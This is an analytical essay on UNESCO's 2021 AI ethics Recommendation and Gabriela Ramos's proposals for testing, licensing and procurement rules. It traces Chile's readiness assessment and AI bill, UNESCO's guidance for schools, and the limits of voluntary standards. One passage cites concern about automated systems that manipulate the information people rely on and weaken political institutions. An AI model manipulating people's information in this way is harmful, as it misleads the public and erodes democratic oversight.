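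The city could reject a bidder that will not answer, write conditions into the contract, or refuse to launch the project. But UNESCO set no score at which a team must stop, and no one has to approve the completed form, so a team could record a harm as catastrophic and very likely and still carry on. The Recommendation asks governments to include external review in such assessments, but in the form UNESCO only asks whether the auditors are internal or external.

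The foundation model is also already on the market by the time the city begins. If OpenAI had used the form before releasing ChatGPT in 2022, its own staff would have filled it in, chosen the conditions for stopping, and decided whether those conditions applied. Only a law could have taken that decision away from the company, and the United States had no such law. As late as May 2024, nobody in the US government could forbid a release because a model was not safe enough, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024).

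### What a test before release can miss

The Midjourney experiment illustrates how hard generative AI is to test. A tester who asked for Black doctors and then for white children would have found no fault, because it appeared only when a prompt combined the two. A general-purpose system allows far more combinations than anyone can try. Medicines are easier to test because the FDA approves them for stated uses.

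Correcting a known fault can also create a new one. Google suspended its image tool after it produced historically false pictures. Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024) discusses this case alongside the Midjourney experiment.

Some harms do not appear in any single product. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) is concerned about automated systems that manipulate the information people rely on and weaken political institutions, and notes that the companies building AI do not bear the cost of such diffuse damage. This supports liability, which would make them pay. But when a million people are each slightly misinformed, few have a reason to sue, and those who do sue technology companies have had little success, according to Sharma (2025) in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*.

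Ramos had a partial reply, because she wanted AI systems assessed after release as well as before it. Regulators monitor medicines after approval for the same reason, and the earlier trials are still useful. Tests before release can catch faults that people know to look for, which by 2022 included false answers and stereotypes. They do less to prevent harm during development, so MacCarthy and Beier want officials to oversee research protocols too. They cite a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI experiments had gone wrong.

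### Would licensing help the largest companies?

Ramos's licensing proposal may conflict with her worry about concentration. An established company can more easily pay for lawyers and evaluators, and wait months for a licence, than a start-up or a university can. Microsoft proposed in 2023 that governments license foundation models, much as they license telecoms operators, and apply existing law to the products built on them. Ramos called initiatives of this kind steps in the right direction, though not enough. She also argued that sound regulation is good for good businesses. Her evidence was that companies with improving environmental and social scores tend to earn higher returns for shareholders, which does not show who could afford a licence.

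However, chips, cloud services and data were enough to concentrate the market without licensing. Requiring every small developer to have a licence would probably do more harm than good, but a government could avoid this by licensing only the handful of most powerful models. Their developers already spend so much on training that an evaluation would add little to their costs. This approach would also be consistent with the Recommendation's warning that certification should not put smaller firms at a disadvantage.

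A greater risk may be that large companies write the standard. In October 2026 Anthropic was promoting a bill under which the US government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, calls it "a bad joke". That is harsh, since the bill is aimed at catastrophes and other laws could supplement it. But harm from false answers, stereotypes and failure to pay authors would hardly ever meet its test, so a licence on those terms would not address most of the dangers on Ramos's 2023 list.

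Sharma proposes licensing AI engineers, as other professionals are licensed, instead of AI products. She thinks government lacks the agility and expertise to solve the problem alone and can be misled by the industry's arguments. A professional duty might help an engineer resist a manager who wants to launch too early, but the public would still not know how much risk the profession ought to accept.

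### From dangerous products to corporate power

In the spring of 2026 Ramos was concerned more with who sets the limits on AI than with listing its harms. Her column on Big Tech and the rules for AI begins with a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had insisted on safeguards against the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Ramos took this as proof that the systems meant to protect the public had failed, since a private company seemed to care more about ethical limits than the government did.

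She still compared AI with medicines, but now asked for safety tests of "high-risk" systems and did not mention a licensing agency. Her main new proposal was to use public procurement, which she put at about 13 per cent of GDP in OECD countries. She said governments could demand transparency and prior testing in their contracts, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and exclude companies that did not meet the requirements. She wanted them to then pass laws that deny AI legal personhood and forbid mass surveillance, taking data without consent, and using AI for profiling and political manipulation. For countries that cannot build large models, she recommended smaller open ones suited to local languages.

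Procurement gives the Ethical Impact Assessment some of the force it otherwise lacks, because a supplier that wants the contract has to answer the questions. It does not reach a chatbot that people use at home. A government can also use its buying power against safeguards, as in the case Ramos began with, where the Pentagon was punishing a supplier for having them. Buying power protects the public only if the buyer wants it to, which is a strong reason for her to have added that "legislation must follow".

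On 12 November 2026 The Business Times published another article by Ramos, under a headline against Big Tech deciding alone which AI risks the public will bear. A month earlier Austin had made a similar complaint about Sam Altman, who had said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Tests can help measure such a risk but cannot determine how much of it is acceptable. The licensing agency Ramos proposed in 2023 would have had to make that judgement every time it approved a model, and it would have answered to a government rather than shareholders.

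## Were governments ready, and did they act on the call?

Ramos recognized that many governments were not ready to regulate generative AI in 2023. In her article that year, she wanted them to hire and retrain people who understood AI, set up high-level offices to coordinate the ministries involved, and create or strengthen a body to supervise the technology. She answered the objection that governments lacked the expertise to regulate AI by saying that this was why they should invest in that expertise. She also wanted AI to be a "State – not a government – policy", presumably so that it would survive an election.

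### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO's tool for finding out how far a country has come is the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM). According to UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*, its staff developed the RAM with a group of experts, starting from the dimensions listed in the Recommendation and looking for concrete indicators of each. There are five dimensions:

- **Legal:** laws on data protection, public procurement, access to information and redress.
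- **Social and cultural:** inclusion, public trust, and policies on health, culture and the environment.
- **Scientific and educational:** research spending, research output and AI skills.
- **Economic:** the labour market and investment in AI.
- **Technical:** internet access, data centres, computing power and official statistics.

A team first answers a long questionnaire about the country, then consults officials, companies, academics and civil society, and finally writes recommendations for a national strategy. The country receives a report, and UNESCO uses the gaps found to decide what help to offer with laws, institutions and training. The government does not have to accept the recommendations or the help.

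### Chile, the first country to finish

Ramos wrote the foreword to UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023), in which she called Chile the first country to complete the process. Foresight Consultancy prepared the diagnosis and drafted the report. Chile's science ministry coordinated the workshops and collected information, and other ministries supplied more. Over 200 people took part in round tables in six regions, and over 100 experts joined online discussions. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the assessment. The government's involvement can give the team good access to information, but it also means the assessment is not an independent audit.

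The team found that Chile had fast internet and a national AI policy dating from 2021, but also serious gaps. It spent only 0.34 per cent of GDP on research and development in 2020. It had no rules yet on how government should buy AI systems, on disinformation, or on redress for people harmed by AI, although some measures were under way. Ramos had argued in her article that the Recommendation would make such redress available, but two years after its adoption Chile, which she was praising as a pioneer, still had no mechanism for it.

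UNESCO made about twenty recommendations. It urged Chile to speed up its bills on personal data and cybersecurity, use procurement rules to promote ethical AI, update the national policy, and help municipalities write their own AI strategies. It also suggested regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under supervision before the full rules apply. Ramos had already rejected a pause in her own name, and UNESCO now did the same in its announcement of the report: "This is not the time for pauses, but for action."

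### From the report to a bill

Chile's government presented an updated AI policy and an AI bill on 2 May 2024, with Azoulay in the audience. UNESCO (2024) announced that both followed the recommendations in its report. This claim is plausible for the policy, because UNESCO had asked for an update, but the government had already decided to revise it and had invited UNESCO to help.

The claim is weaker for the bill. CADE's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* reports that it merges a government proposal with a parliamentary one and draws on UNESCO and OECD recommendations. The law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Chile* lists the European Union's AI Act and the OECD's principles as the bill's inspirations, but not UNESCO. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026), the Senate also gives the EU law as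 the model. The bill takes its legal structure from the EU, sorting AI systems into four levels of risk and setting up a supervisor that can audit high-risk systems and impose fines. Its ban on social scoring matches both the Recommendation and the EU law, so UNESCO may have helped to make that idea acceptable.

Chile's AI law is also still a bill, which the Chamber of Deputies passed on 13 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. In early November 2026 a Senate committee unanimously approved it in principle and provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments. By then Chile had a new government, which wanted requirements to depend more on how and where people use a system, according to La Tribuna's *Chile avanza hacia una ley que podría prohibir usos de la inteligencia* (2026). Experts quoted by Corvalán (2026), in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno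 en la ley*, warned that it would be difficult to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. UNESCO's report had recommended "adaptive" governance and sandboxes, so the new government could also cite it in favour of a looser law. Ramos had hoped that a "State policy" would prevent this kind of reversal.

Chile did act on personal data. Lawwwing, a compliance company, wrote in 2026 that the country's new data protection law was a few months from taking effect. UNESCO had asked Chile to speed up the reform, but Chile had begun it without UNESCO.

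The best evidence of influence may be less formal. Aisén Etcheverry, then Chile's science minister, said in UN News' *How to develop ‘ethical AI’ and avoid potential dangers* (2024) that the Recommendation had "really helped us to develop critical thinking about AI". Her government had also issued instructions to public bodies on using AI responsibly. She gave the example of a benefits agency that used a model to predict who was least likely to claim what they were owed, then sent someone to visit them. She was speaking after a UNESCO forum and had good reason to be polite, but she was also describing actions her government had taken.

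### How many countries were acting?

UNESCO and Ramos gave four figures in 2023 for the number of countries involved.

| Date and source | Countries | What they were doing |
|---|---|---|
| March, Fox News on UNESCO's call | More than 40 | Working with UNESCO on national "checks and balances" for AI |
| June, Ramos | Nearly 30 | Starting to use the Recommendation to enact national laws |
| July–September, Ramos | More than 30 | Working with UNESCO on national "checks and balances" for AI |
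| October, Ramos's address to the IGF | 50 | Working with UNESCO to deploy the RAM |

These figures count different things, so they do not show that support fell by a quarter after the March call and then rose sharply. A country can cooperate with UNESCO without starting an assessment, and can finish an assessment without passing a law. "Nearly 30" is the only figure about legislation. It counts countries that had begun using the Recommendation for legislation, which could mean anything from a bill in parliament to a first meeting of officials.

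The drop from "more than 40" to "more than 30" is harder to explain, because UNESCO and Ramos described the activity in almost the same words. Perhaps the first figure included countries that had only shown interest. Ramos introduced her "more than 30" with "As we said", although her earlier figure in the article was about laws. She seems to have treated cooperation and legislation as nearly the same thing.

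The October figure is also weak evidence of results. Ramos told the forum that UNESCO was still piloting the RAM, and Chile, the first country to complete it, published its report that year, so few if any of the other governments can have finished. ITEdgeNews reported that in November 2023, on the second anniversary of the Recommendation, UNESCO again asked governments to speed up, which suggests that they had not answered its call in March.

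### Schools and universities

UNESCO acted most directly on ChatGPT in education, where Stefania Giannini, not Ramos, was the official in charge. On 25 May 2023, more than 40 education ministers met online to discuss chatbots in the classroom. UNESCO called it the first global meeting of its kind. UN Geneva's *UNESCO unveils new AI roadmap for classrooms* reports that the ministers worried about false or biased answers and about how to adapt teaching and exams.

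A new survey that UNESCO brought to the meeting found that under 10 per cent of more than 450 schools and universities had policies or formal guidance on generative AI. DJS Research's *Less than 10% of educational institutions have formal guidance on generative AI* (2023) reports that 13 per cent of universities had guidance, compared with 7 per cent of schools, and that a fifth of respondents did not know whether their institution had any. Where guidance existed, 40 per cent of it was spoken rather than written. Only two institutions had more or less banned the tools.

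The survey was quick and informal. *Survey on institutional polices and guidance concerning the educational use*, Saito's circular to schools, asked national coordinators of UNESCO's school network to pass on a form with fewer than ten questions. One school leader or teacher was to complete it by 19 May, taking three or four minutes. The universities also came from a UNESCO network. Institutions that choose to join these networks and answer surveys are not typical, and a teacher may not know what the head has decided. The results for institutions with guidance are based on about 45 replies at most.

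Even so, a more careful survey would probably have reached a similar conclusion. Schools with links to UNESCO are, if anything, more likely than others to follow an international debate about AI, and ChatGPT was only six months old. The survey was good evidence that written rules were rare, but it could not show how common they were in any one country, whether teachers were coping without them, or why they were missing. UNESCO later blamed the result "largely" on the lack of national regulations, according to GovTech, but a survey of schools' own policies cannot establish that. The Silo's *Seven Steps For Countries To Regulate Generative AI In Education* has a better sign that governments were unprepared. It says only seven countries had reported that they had, or were preparing, training on AI for teachers.

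UNESCO published its *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* on 7 September 2023. It asked governments to require protection of pupils' data and to consider a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in class. It also said schools should check that a system is suitable before pupils use it. Azoulay said in UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools* that generative AI could be "a tremendous opportunity for human development" but could also cause harm, and that it should not be used in education without public engagement and government safeguards.

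The guidance set out seven steps for governments:

1. Adopt or develop general data protection law.
2. Revise and fund national AI strategies.
3. Turn ethical principles into enforceable rules.
4. Apply or update copyright law to AI-made content.
5. Look for gaps in existing regulation.
6. Train teachers and researchers.
7. Debate the long-term effects in public.

Most of this restates the Recommendation for schools. The age limit is more specific and easier to apply, because an education ministry can enforce it in classrooms without any AI company's consent, though the ministry cannot stop a twelve-year-old from using a chatbot at home.

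Universities have since caught up somewhat. EdCentral's *UNESCO survey* reports that nearly two-thirds of institutions in UNESCO's university networks had guidance or were writing it. Media and Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal* cites a 2025 UNESCO survey in which only 19 per cent of higher education institutions had a formal AI policy. The figures are compatible because the first includes guidance still in draft. Meanwhile, 95 per cent of British undergraduates were using generative AI by 2025/26.

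### Assessments and reports up to 2026

In a submission to a UN commission, UNESCO (2025) said that over 70 countries were implementing the RAM. That figure does not separate finished assessments from those that have barely started, and the pace varies a great deal. Ramos wrote in 2023 that India would "soon pilot" the RAM, but India did not launch its report until February 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kazakhstan was only beginning its assessment in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

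Money from outside UNESCO's regular budget has helped determine how quickly the work proceeds. The McGovern Foundation funds projects covering 15 countries, Japan funds projects covering 24, and the European Commission supports one covering 18.

The assessments show that many countries were far from being able to regulate AI. In South Africa, 15 per cent of people had basic computer skills, compared with a world average of about 44 per cent. Indonesia was spending 0.2 per cent of GDP on research and development. In Kenya, 17 per cent of people in rural areas had internet access, compared with 44 per cent in towns. In Chile, ministries had trouble coordinating and sharing data with each other. A government in this position can pass an AI law fairly quickly, but it will struggle to find people to enforce it. Ramos was right to treat capacity as a separate problem.

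It is much less clear what governments have done with the results. For 2024, UNESCO reported helping 60 states integrate the Recommendation into laws and policies, but that figure does not measure how many laws were passed. States are also supposed to report on their progress every four years, which would put the first round around the end of 2025, but it is unclear how many did so. Governments write these reports about themselves, so even a complete set would need checking.

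There seems to be no independent evaluation of the Recommendation's effect on national law. Nearly all the claims of success come from UNESCO or from governments working with it. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2026), which examines how UN bodies are run, reviewed UNESCO's management and found that UNESCO had improved its evaluation work but was not yet using the findings systematically to plan its programmes.

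### Did the EU AI Act owe anything to UNESCO?

The Recommendation probably had little influence on the EU AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation, so the Act's basic design cannot have come from the finished text. Both documents support human oversight and reject social scoring, but officials in Brussels and Paris were working on similar problems at the same time, so the overlap doesn't prove that one side copied the other.

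UNESCO has had a useful role in preparing for the Act's enforcement, although the law itself was the EU's. In her address to the IGF, Ramos announced a project with the Dutch authority for digital infrastructure, supported by the European Commission, to help Dutch and other European authorities supervise AI.

Elsewhere too, legislators have tended to follow the EU. Chile's bill is one of several recent ones in Latin America, a region that Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, describes as following the EU model. This is understandable, because the Act contains definitions, duties and penalties that legislators can adapt, whereas those who start from the Recommendation have to write most of these themselves.

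### The United States returns, and prepares to leave

Ramos thought the return of the United States in 2023 was perhaps the most striking sign of UNESCO's growing influence. She quoted Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, who had told Congress that UNESCO was working on rules and norms for AI and that the United States wanted to be "at the table".

His remark partly supports her, since the US government evidently thought UNESCO's work on AI mattered enough to use it as an argument in Congress. But a country may want to be a member so that it can shape the rules, or keep rivals from shaping them, without intending to follow them at home. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, is still a member in early December 2026, but it plans to leave at the end of the month and will then once again have no vote in UNESCO.

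Ramos has left UNESCO, and Khaled El-Enany of Egypt succeeded Azoulay as Director-General in November 2025. He sees a "moderating" role for UNESCO in the debate on AI, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Unesco pode exercer papel "moderador" no debate sobre IA, afirma diretor* (2026). That sounds more modest than the 2023 claim that UNESCO already had all the necessary safeguards.

### The case against voluntary standards

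Critics of voluntary standards argue that the companies and governments that most need restraining can ignore them, and some of the best evidence for this comes from UNESCO. At its forum in Slovenia in February 2024, Microsoft and other companies signed an agreement on ethical AI. According to a UNESCO press release, the agreement treats testing before release, which Ramos had demanded, as essential. But it was only a promise by the companies. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance* describes a later study by the two organizations, which found that only a small percentage of companies reported assessing their effects on human rights or ethics, and that very few disclosed outside audits of their AI systems. Some companies may do such assessments without publishing them, in which case the public cannot check them.

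While preparing its recommendation, UNESCO explained that such texts are "intended to influence the development of national laws and practices". This is a fair reply to anyone who expects UNESCO to police companies itself. It also makes national laws the proper test of success, and by that test the results are limited. In Chile, UNESCO gave a willing government advice, publicity and some support for reforms the government had already started. It had much less to offer unwilling governments.

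The UN human rights office under Michelle Bachelet had been blunter in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It recommended banning AI applications that could not comply with human rights law, and moratoriums on the sale and use of high-risk systems. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, count both her office's report and the Recommendation among the foundations of the UN's work on AI. Bachelet's proposals were not binding either, but they were clearer about what governments should prohibit, and she presented a halt as an ordinary tool of regulation. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. At the first dialogue, in July 2026, the panel reported that guardrails were urgently needed.
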